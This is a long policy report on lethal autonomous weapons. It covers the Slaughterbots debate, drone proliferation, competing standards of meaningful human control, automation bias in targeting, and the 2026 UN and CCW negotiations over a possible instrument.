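Scharre, by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied in an engineering magazine. IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) calls the film effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the main objection, which is that the film depends on four assumptions that range from questionable to "completely fanciful":

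- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the technology was already too widespread for anyone to prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can prevent them from using cars to attack crowds. He argued that a ban would not stop those attackers, while the mass attacks in the film would require a government to make the weapons and then lose control of them. He also said that defences already existed, and that even chicken wire could stop drones as small as the ones in the film.

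Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They considered it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They argued that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would fail, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

Scharre closed the exchange the following month in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The article says that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because they have different expectations of politics and institutions. Scharre also made predictions that can now be compared with events. He had just seen reports of 13 homemade drones attacking a Russian air base in Syria, and he expected more such attacks.

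| Claim | Made by | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state drone attacks will become more frequent and larger | Scharre | Much more frequent, and some have been larger |
| Their drones will become more autonomous and eventually cooperate | Scharre | No documented case by a non-state actor |
| Non-state actors are unlikely to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction | Scharre | Correct so far |
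| It is fanciful or doubtful that terrorists will get military-grade weapons | Scharre | Doubtful, since Iranian-developed drones reached the Houthis |
| Autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction | Russell and co-authors | Has not happened, but factories now make small drones by the million |

Scharre's forecasts have matched events better than Russell's, but events do not refute Russell. He warned about what would become possible once factories mass-produced autonomous weapons. That condition has not been met, because most of the millions of small drones that armies now buy each year need pilots. If Russia puts target-selection software on all its cheapest drones, the supply that Russell feared could exist within a few years.

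Russell and Scharre have also refined their positions. Russell told the Lords committee that software would spread whatever governments did, and that a ban should target mass production of the weapons themselves. He accepted that Islamic State could buy and convert civilian drones, but doubted that it could have run a factory making millions of them. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) that going from existing drones to fully autonomous weapons would be a small technical step. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and did not really cooperate with one another, and that large swarms would probably arrive over the next several decades.

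Autonomous target selection is also not always as important for mass attacks as the film made it seem. A drone can follow a stored route to a building without a pilot, and the person who enters the route chooses the target. An attacker could already launch several long-range drones at once this way. Target-selection software adds most when targets move or when nobody knows their locations in advance.

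### From garages to factories

The Russian Molniya shows that a few people can design a combat drone without a state's help, but not produce it in large numbers. Volunteers designed it in garages with cheap materials and ordinary commercial electronics, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. Bondar writes that hundreds of similar garage projects existed. The Molniya became different when the government paid to expand its production and a company took over supervising the manufacturing.

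Volunteers took on much of the early risk, soldiers tested the designs at the front, and the government then paid for one that had proved useful. In August 2025 the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov agreed to work with Project Archangel to choose more designs by independent developers for mass production.

State money has greatly increased Russia's drone output. The country made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, and its production of long-range drones then grew fivefold in less than a year, according to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025). The government has also involved schoolchildren, some of whom help build or test drones with military uses. But money alone is not enough. Kronshtadt, which promoted drone swarms for years without any sign of using them in combat, depended on government contracts and was reportedly heading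 for bankruptcy by August 2025.

An armed group can copy the early stage of building drones in a garage, but the later stages are harder because they require steady funding, a safe place to build the drones and frequent combat to test them in. The Houthis and some groups in Myanmar have at least some of these, while a lone attacker has none.

States can also supply finished weapons, which lets others skip these stages. *Russian-Made Shahed-136 Drones Hit Africa's Sahel Conflict* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Mali's army used Shahed-type drones in July 2026. ACLED says Sudan's army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the rival Rapid Support Forces get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before, according to figures in The Independent's *Drones are making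 Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

A small state or an armed group with a powerful backer could probably get autonomous weapons faster from a supplier than by building them with downloaded software. If the supplier adds target-selection software to a drone it already exports, the buyer gets that capability without developing anything.

### Explosives, testing and the usefulness of human pilots

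Better AI does not make explosives easier to get. States and armed groups already fighting a war have them, but for a lone attacker, getting them may be the largest obstacle, because most countries control explosives closely and attempts to obtain them can alert the police.

States, armed groups and lone attackers also differ in their ability to test such weapons. A state has firing ranges and engineers who can examine failures. An armed group that holds territory can test drones there or in combat, but with each failure it may lose a drone it cannot easily replace. A lone attacker has to test in secret and may not discover a fault until the attack. Even an attacker who accepts many recognition errors needs the weapon to fly and detonate reliably.

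Many armed groups also have little reason to replace their pilots. Russell himself told the Lords committee that autonomy offers no particular advantage to a group converting a few civilian drones, because human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future. Cartels and insurgents have indeed rapidly increased their attacks with piloted drones, which they can redirect at any moment and use to film the result for propaganda.

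That could change if their opponents used more jamming, as it did for Russia and Ukraine. By then, an insurgent group might be able to buy or copy software that an army had already tested.

Scharre's argument about defences is strongest for places that governments can prepare, such as airports and military bases. Guns, nets and interceptor drones can stop both autonomous and piloted drones. Jamming the operator's signal does not stop an autonomous drone, so a government that relied mainly on jammers would have to buy other defences.

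Defending many places at once is expensive, especially for a poor state. Milnes estimated that it cost Mali $3 million to $5 million to bring one combat unit to the capital, while its opponents could attack with a few drones and several dozen fighters for a fraction of that. Even rich states have gaps in their defences. In 2019, drones and missiles reached Saudi Arabia's oil facilities despite the country's advanced air defences.

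## What does meaningful human control require?

At a minimum, meaningful human control requires a person who understands what a weapon is likely to do, knows enough about the place to decide whether to use it there, and can limit its effects. Few governments dispute this, but governments disagree about whether a commander can do all of it before launch or whether someone must still be able to stop or redirect the weapon when the situation changes. The UN expert group's September 2026 wording, "control and human judgment", does not settle the question.

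### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 (2013), a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm caused by weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a paper on UK government policy, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons adopted it. Their argument started from two situations that almost everyone rejects. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will hit. Because that person is formally in the loop, campaigners needed a stricter test than whether a human is present.

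Article 36 has described "meaningful human control" as a placeholder that expresses agreement that some human control is necessary but leaves open how much. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Eklund reviewed the proposed definitions and concluded that the concept was still too vague to use in regulation. Eklund also warned that a careless definition could rule out existing weapons that hardly anyone objects to.

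### Four accounts of control

Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where the weapon will operate
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed these ideas in a briefing paper the same year. In their account, control depends on design, testing and training before a war, commanders' judgements about particular attacks during it, and accountability for the results afterwards.

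Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a more permissive account in a primer, CNAS (2015). Drawing on how armed forces already use weapons, they identified three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. The account doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene after launch, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid outlawing every missile that cannot be recalled. But a missile usually flies for minutes towards a target its user has chosen, while a drone may spend an hour searching for one.

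The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account in 2018, based on a theory of moral responsibility. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the weapon should hold fire too. Their "tracing" condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly blame them for what it does.

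On this account, an autonomous system could meet both conditions for control without anyone steering it, while a pilot who approves whatever appears on the screen might meet neither. Compliance is hard to check because an inspector can see whether a weapon has an off switch, but would need a great many tests to learn whether it responds to the right reasons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) instead derive the requirements from the purposes of control. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, someone should be accountable, and a moral agent rather than a machine should make decisions that affect people's lives and property. They consider it crucial how a human and the weapon last interact before it uses force, so they reject relying on control at the planning stage alone. They also reject a uniform standard for all weapons, because a gun that shoots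 down missiles poses different risks from a drone over a town.

### American and Chinese standards

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (May 2026) describes it as the foundation of US policy. Weapons covered by the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", and must undergo realistic testing and legal review. They must also complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

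The directive sets no fixed level of judgement, and American officials defend this as a strength. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. For example, the Lieber Institute says a defensive system under drone attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. The United States also argues that too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure commanders' responsibility. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

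Such a standard is weak because it is hard to tell when anyone has broken it. A commander who thinks about an attack for an hour and one who thinks for ten seconds can both say they used an appropriate level of judgment. A Lieber Institute analysis that is fairly sympathetic to the American approach warns that the standard could become a formality without further safeguards.

China took a different route in a 2022 working paper for the CCW, which describes an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features:

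1. It is powerful enough to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

Readers generally take this to mean that a weapon must have all five features to qualify, which makes the category very small. Few armies would want a weapon that attacked anything and could not be stopped, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The paper also describes acceptable autonomous weapons, which comply with humanitarian law and can be suspended by humans at any time. Many real designs would fit neither description. For example, a drone that looks only for tanks but has no radio link is not indiscriminate, but no one can suspend it.

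Russia's position leaves even more to each government. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important part of obeying the law but said states should decide its forms and methods themselves.

### The UN draft and its change of wording

The GGE on LAWS came much closer to practical limits in its rolling text of December 2025. Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The text then lists measures that states should take:

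- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the operation
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself
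- have a human in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics

These measures roughly match the categories used by UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, which are control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment where it operates, and control through human–machine interaction during use. The first two are possible without a working radio link, but an operator needs one to intervene.

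In September 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" would describe only "judgment", and moving the idea of context into a separate paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Its delegate said people could exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and activation. The United Kingdom added that armed forces control their people and equipment in many ways, of which human mechanisms are only one part.

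Pakistan replied that people always take the control measures too, since they set the area, duration and target profile. Leaving out "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway called even the old phrase a major concession. Greece also preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the next sentence of the proposal made clear that humans exercise the control.

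That sentence was also disputed. It allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway feared that, under this wording, a single determination before activation would always be enough. The legal duty of constant care can require reassessing an attack as circumstances change, so Norway wanted people to still be able to act on their judgements while the weapon was operating.

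Singapore thought this kind of wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that it meant only that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. Israel objected that even the chair's milder sentence might require a human determination for each use.

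Pakistan also argued that the American term "care" was not a substitute for control, because care is a standard of conduct and control requires the capacity to act. A commander could take great care before launching a drone and still be unable to affect what it did next. The ICRC took a position between the two camps, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself.

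The group kept the reversed phrase when it adopted its report on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch summarised the result as requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the scope more narrowly, as humanitarian law only, and says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The group removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four largely overlap with the first element on Article 36's list. In den Bosch's summary mentions a more modest requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

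Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that it put on record that evening. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control in every phase. This is Turkey's own interpretation and cannot bind anyone else. The ICRC had also said that control over effects follows from existing law. Turkey and the ICRC could therefore agree that the report creates no new standard but disagree about what existing law requires. The wording may also change again, because states agreed in November to "elaborate" an instrument, as Løvold reports.

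### Twenty drones over a two-kilometre square

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to spend one hour searching a square two kilometres on each side. They are ordered to attack "military trucks". Each drone can strike once, and none has a radio link. Scouts have seen five army trucks in the square and no other trucks, but a road crosses it, and a civilian truck drives in every ten minutes on average.

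During the hour, about six civilian lorries will enter, so the commander knows about only five of the 11 lorries that the drones might see. In a ten-minute search, that would be five of six, and in an eight-hour search, five of 53. The software would be the same in each case, but the commander's knowledge would become more out of date the longer the search lasted.

Enlarging the area has a similar effect. A square 20 kilometres on each side covers 400 square kilometres instead of four, and may contain villages, farms and a hospital that the scouts never visited. The table applies each standard to the original order, to a larger and longer search, and to an order that leaves out the word "military".

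| Standard | Original order | 20 km square, eight hours | "Trucks" instead of "military trucks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful, since nobody can intervene | Fails | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the drones are well tested and the commander knows the road | Fails without far more information | Fails if civilian lorries are likely |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether the drones would hold fire when the commander would | Same test, with many more situations to get right | Fails, because the drones ignore a difference that matters |
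| US directive | Probably passes after testing and review | No fixed limit, so the commander's judgement decides | The law of war rules it out, whatever the level of judgement |
| China's five features | Not unacceptable | Not unacceptable | Not unacceptable unless the drones also learn and change |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Probably passes | Has a perimeter and a time limit, but the effects may be too hard to anticipate | Fails, because not all trucks are military objects |

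The UN draft sets no maximum area or duration. The ICRC defended this in September, saying that the details would vary from case to case but that all the measures were together the minimum required. Israel and Canada regarded them as options to choose from according to circumstances. If the measures are optional, a commander could drop the time limit and argue that the perimeter was enough.

The two readings of "control and human judgment" differ most over events after launch. Suppose that half an hour into the search, families fleeing a nearby town drive into the square in old army lorries. On Israel's reading, the commander already exercised judgement by choosing the square, the hour and the target, but on Norway's, the new situation may require another judgement, and someone must be able to act on it. Nobody can do that without a radio link, so Norway's reading would favour a much shorter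 search, or drones that return or shut down unless somebody renews the order.

Another question is whether a mission counts as one attack or many. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that humans should control individual attacks, not just whole operations. If a mission of 20 strikes is one attack, the commander's single decision covers them all, but if each strike is a separate attack, a machine makes the final choice in all 20.

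A limit on the number of engagements would help here. Norway described it as a practical way to require a new authorisation after a certain number of engagements. In den Bosch's September proposal left it out, since the limit on the scale of the operation arguably covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. With five known trucks, an obvious limit would be five strikes. But drones that cannot communicate cannot count one another's strikes, so the commander could enforce the limit only by launching five drones instead of 20.

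The drones might also work as a network, with one finding a truck and another striking it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the adopted definition covers weapons and components "operating together", and that the components involved may change during an operation. To control such a network, people need to understand the combination of drones as well as each drone, but they may not know the combination in advance.

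### What changes when words describe the target

Describing the target in ordinary words makes the order itself easier to control. The commander, the operator and a legal adviser can all read "military trucks", argue about it, and change it themselves to "military trucks, but not ambulances". With an older system, they might have had to trust that a stored profile or a numbered object class meant what its label suggested.

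The commander will find it harder to foresee what the model will count as a match. To the commander, a truck is military because of who owns it and what it does, but the model classifies it only by its appearance. It might match a farmer's army-surplus lorry or a green fire engine, and miss a civilian van full of ammunition. A military ambulance would fit the original description, although the law protects it. Changing the description to "army lorry", which means much the same thing to a British soldier, might also change the matches.

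If a detector recognises 30 classes of object, engineers can test all 30 before anyone uses it. They cannot test every phrase that a vision-language model accepts, because the number is unlimited, and good results for "military trucks" are little evidence that the model can identify "vehicles supplying the enemy". The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. It is unclear whether typing a new phrase counts as a modification. If it does not, a soldier can change the target after the review without altering the approved software or needing a new review.

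One solution would be to let soldiers choose only from a list of phrases that engineers had tested in similar terrain. That would restore much of an older system's predictability but give up much of the flexibility that makes general models attractive. The ICRC also asked the group to reinstate language limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature. "Tanks" would meet that limit, but "trucks carrying ammunition" would not, because those trucks are military only by their use.

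Limits on time and area can partly compensate for a vague description. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, calls such limits "boxed autonomy". It says they may reduce the harm from the weapon's behaviour inside the box but do not make the weapon itself more predictable. If the square contained only five army trucks, it would hardly matter which vehicles the model classified as "military", but it would matter a great deal once other vehicles drove in.

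### Automation bias and approvals that take seconds

Keeping a radio link and asking a person to approve every strike would meet many of these objections, provided the person really decides. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, can undermine that decision. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, those participants were more likely to miss it than people working without the aid. Some also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the accurate instruments in front of them.

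Studies of doctors show a similar effect. In a 2012 review of computer systems that advise on medical decisions, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Doctors usually have more time and better information than drone operators, so the effect on drone operators could be larger, though the review did not measure this.

People's reliance on AI advice varies with their experience of AI, but it doesn't rise or fall steadily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024 on an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could therefore make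 operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice did so when they could check the answer by eye, which takes time.

A supervisor of many drones has little time to check each target. If 20 drones each asked for approval once every two minutes, one supervisor would have six seconds per request. In that time a person may notice that a vehicle marked as a target is obviously a bus, but could hardly find out whether an army lorry is carrying refugees. Ten supervisors would have a minute per request, but the army would then lose most of the personnel savings that made the software attractive.

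The best-known real example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly generated tens of thousands of possible human targets in Gaza after October 2023. The Lieber Institute describes operators who spent as little as 20 seconds on each target and often acted as a rubber stamp, even though about 10% of the recommendations were reportedly wrong. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says its analysts check targets independently. Lavender recommended people for attack but did not launch weapons, so it does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But if the reports are accurate, its operators had less real influence over who died than the commander in the example, who at least studied the square before launching the drones.

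A minimum time per decision is one possible remedy, but it would be unworkable against incoming missiles, and people can stare at a screen for a minute without thinking. How often operators reject wrong recommendations would be better evidence of judgement. An army could measure that by inserting false targets into training exercises, and count approval as human control only if its operators caught most of them. The GGE on LAWS draft is less specific, calling for understandable interfaces, training on what the weapon can and cannot do, and measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

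## What have governments agreed, and what do they still dispute?

Governments have agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. They also accept that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that armed forces must use them with control and human judgment. But they disagree about whether to write new binding law. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves until 2028 to draw up an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Most parties want a treaty, but Russia and the United States do not.

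### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

According to Digital Watch, the CCW's parties decided in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017.

In 2019 the Group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. Another principle is that the technology should not be described as if it were human. The principles are not binding, and most restate duties that governments had already accepted.

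The Group's mandate then became more specific. In December 2021 a review conference told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The November 2023 mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Norway later stressed the words "of an instrument", arguing that states had asked for the building blocks of an actual instrument, not just more ideas about the weapons.

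Some governments also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but cannot bind its members. It has adopted three resolutions on these weapons:

| Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
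| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | That CCW parties complete the elements of an instrument |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) is the official record of the third vote. The resolution asks the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations" but does not specify that the result should be binding, so a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty.

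Talks on the same subject moved much more slowly in the CCW. By late 2025, 44 states had submitted a paper to its annual meeting saying that they were ready to negotiate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next sessions.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The Group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On the last day the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a session run past midnight without officially missing its deadline. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, although the report is dated the 4th.

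In den Bosch described its contents to the parties the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. The report contains:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgment, with measures for carrying it out
- measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life
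- provisions on responsibility and accountability

The report's prohibitions add little to existing law, because they restrict weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which states are already forbidden to use. The ICRC told the same meeting that the report restates general principles and rules but doesn't turn them into specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons.

The draft that the Group had received in July went further and would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Brazil complained that the final report left out this prohibition, which it believes already exists, because the omission could cast doubt on an established rule. Panama tried to prevent that reading by stating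 for the record that nothing in the report could weaken the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

The delegations even disagreed about how to interpret the report they had adopted. Supporters of new rules have long favoured a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. France and Spain said the report follows that approach, while Cuba regretted that the report does not properly reflect it. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report refers only to each state's existing obligations.

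Le Poidevin, a Reuters journalist, reported during the final session that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries present supported. Austria later described fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. The American delegate presented the outcome as a collective success on some of the hardest questions in humanitarian law.

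Both camps said some of the same issues were unresolved, including when states should review a modified weapon. The United States wanted more time to discuss this, and France and Ireland regretted the lack of an agreement.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists give different figures for how many states support a treaty, partly because they count different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began. These must include some outside the CCW, which has 128 parties. A narrower group of 76 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft. Of these, 70 are CCW parties, a majority of the CCW's membership, though some of the 76 have not said that the result should be binding.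 The 76 also gave their support before the final cuts to the text.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the November conference.

Support is weaker among the states that participate most. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the Group's formal session in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Many of the active states have large armed forces or arms industries, so they have more to lose from restrictions and more experts to send to Geneva.

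The positions that delegations took in September 2026 range from immediate negotiations to more discussion:

| State | What it wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | Negotiations on binding rules | More than ten years of talks have prepared the ground |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with political commitments alongside it | More of the same talks would not match the urgency |
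| France | Possibly a mandate to negotiate, but would accept another that commands consensus | Several technical and legal points need more work |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Rules for new technologies should develop within the CCW |
| Singapore | Possibly more legal and technical work first | A treaty without the main military powers would not be effective |
| India | Further deliberations, with enough time | The technology is changing and states face different threats |
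| United States | Several years of detailed work on how existing law applies | Important legal and technical questions remain open |
| Russia | A forum for further discussion | No convincing case for new restrictions |

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a new protocol to the CCW. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that an expert group open to all parties would have met for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft protocol later that year. The 25 days were two and a half times what the previous group had in any one year. The proposal listed no prohibitions of its own, but the negotiators were to build on the September report.

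UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed in August for treaty negotiations, and Pope Leo XIV also supported binding rules. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reports about it by Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of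 a binding protocol.

The delegates reached a deal at about 4.30 on the morning of 21 November, a day late:

| | Proposal of the seven states | US proposal | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 days in 2027 | Five years | Report due in 2028 |
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Discuss guidelines | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Voluntary | Undecided |

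Supporters of a treaty gave up the most in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so a failed conference could have left the CCW with no official talks on autonomous weapons. That would have mattered much less to Russia, which considers existing law sufficient.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. One reason to object anyway is that a widely accepted treaty rule can eventually become customary international law, which also applies to states that never signed. Turkey was clearly worried about this in September, when it put on record that accepting the report did not mean it regarded the wording as settled customary law. India gave a different reason for caution, warning that new rules should not stigmatise emerging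 technologies.

Supporters could also try to call a conference on an additional protocol by majority vote. Article 8 of the CCW allows this if the majority includes at least 18 parties, and Panama suggested exploring this route. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate would be enough. But the CCW's practice of consensus would probably still give Russia a veto over the result.

Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A majority could then set the rules without the states that object. Russia, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the work between forums, and so has South Africa, which supports negotiations. For now, even many states that want a treaty would prefer negotiations that include the major military powers.

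### What "elaborate" could mean

The new mandate is for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Campaigners had wanted "negotiate" instead of "elaborate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement".

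The Group's 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but states were then supposed to produce "possible measures". In 2023 the task became elements of an instrument, and now it is the instrument itself. This is real progress, though it took five years and still leaves the most disputed question open.

The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. That committee's mandate was to write a convention from the start, whereas the CCW's parties will have to decide as they go along whether to produce one, and any of them can refuse.

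Løvold had predicted in October that the United States and Russia would push for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline. They kept the veto but did not get a mandate limited to voluntary measures. The expert group has to report by 2028, although the parties can extend the talks again.

The CCW's record gives little reason to expect a quick result. The Guardian reported that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its last new restrictions on weapons came in 1996, when it tightened the rules on mines. The protocol it adopted in 2003 mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

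### Is existing humanitarian law enough?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, because the law's rules apply whether a human or a computer aims the weapon. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat those rules or prohibit weapons that can comply with them. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, so banning them in advance might lead to more deaths.

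The United States also wants to start from existing law, but it proposed further clarification of how that law applies, and voluntary exchanges in which governments explain their practice to one another. These exchanges could begin without a treaty and adapt as the technology changes.

Austria replied that, without common rules, every government will develop its own interpretation. In the example of the 20 drones searching for military trucks, two armies could both accept that they may attack only military objectives, yet one could limit the search to ten minutes while the other allowed eight hours. General humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on how old a commander's information may be or how large an area a machine may search.

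Turkey's statement in September supports Austria's argument. Turkey said each state would carry out legal reviews of weapons according to its own obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that explicitly requires such reviews. The United States, India and Israel have not joined it either, although the American directive on autonomous weapons requires a review as national policy. States that agree on the same text can therefore have different duties under it.

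Voluntary exchanges could narrow some of these differences, especially among allies. But a state can decline to explain its practice, and the states that cause the most concern may have the least reason to take part. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common obligations and standards that last.

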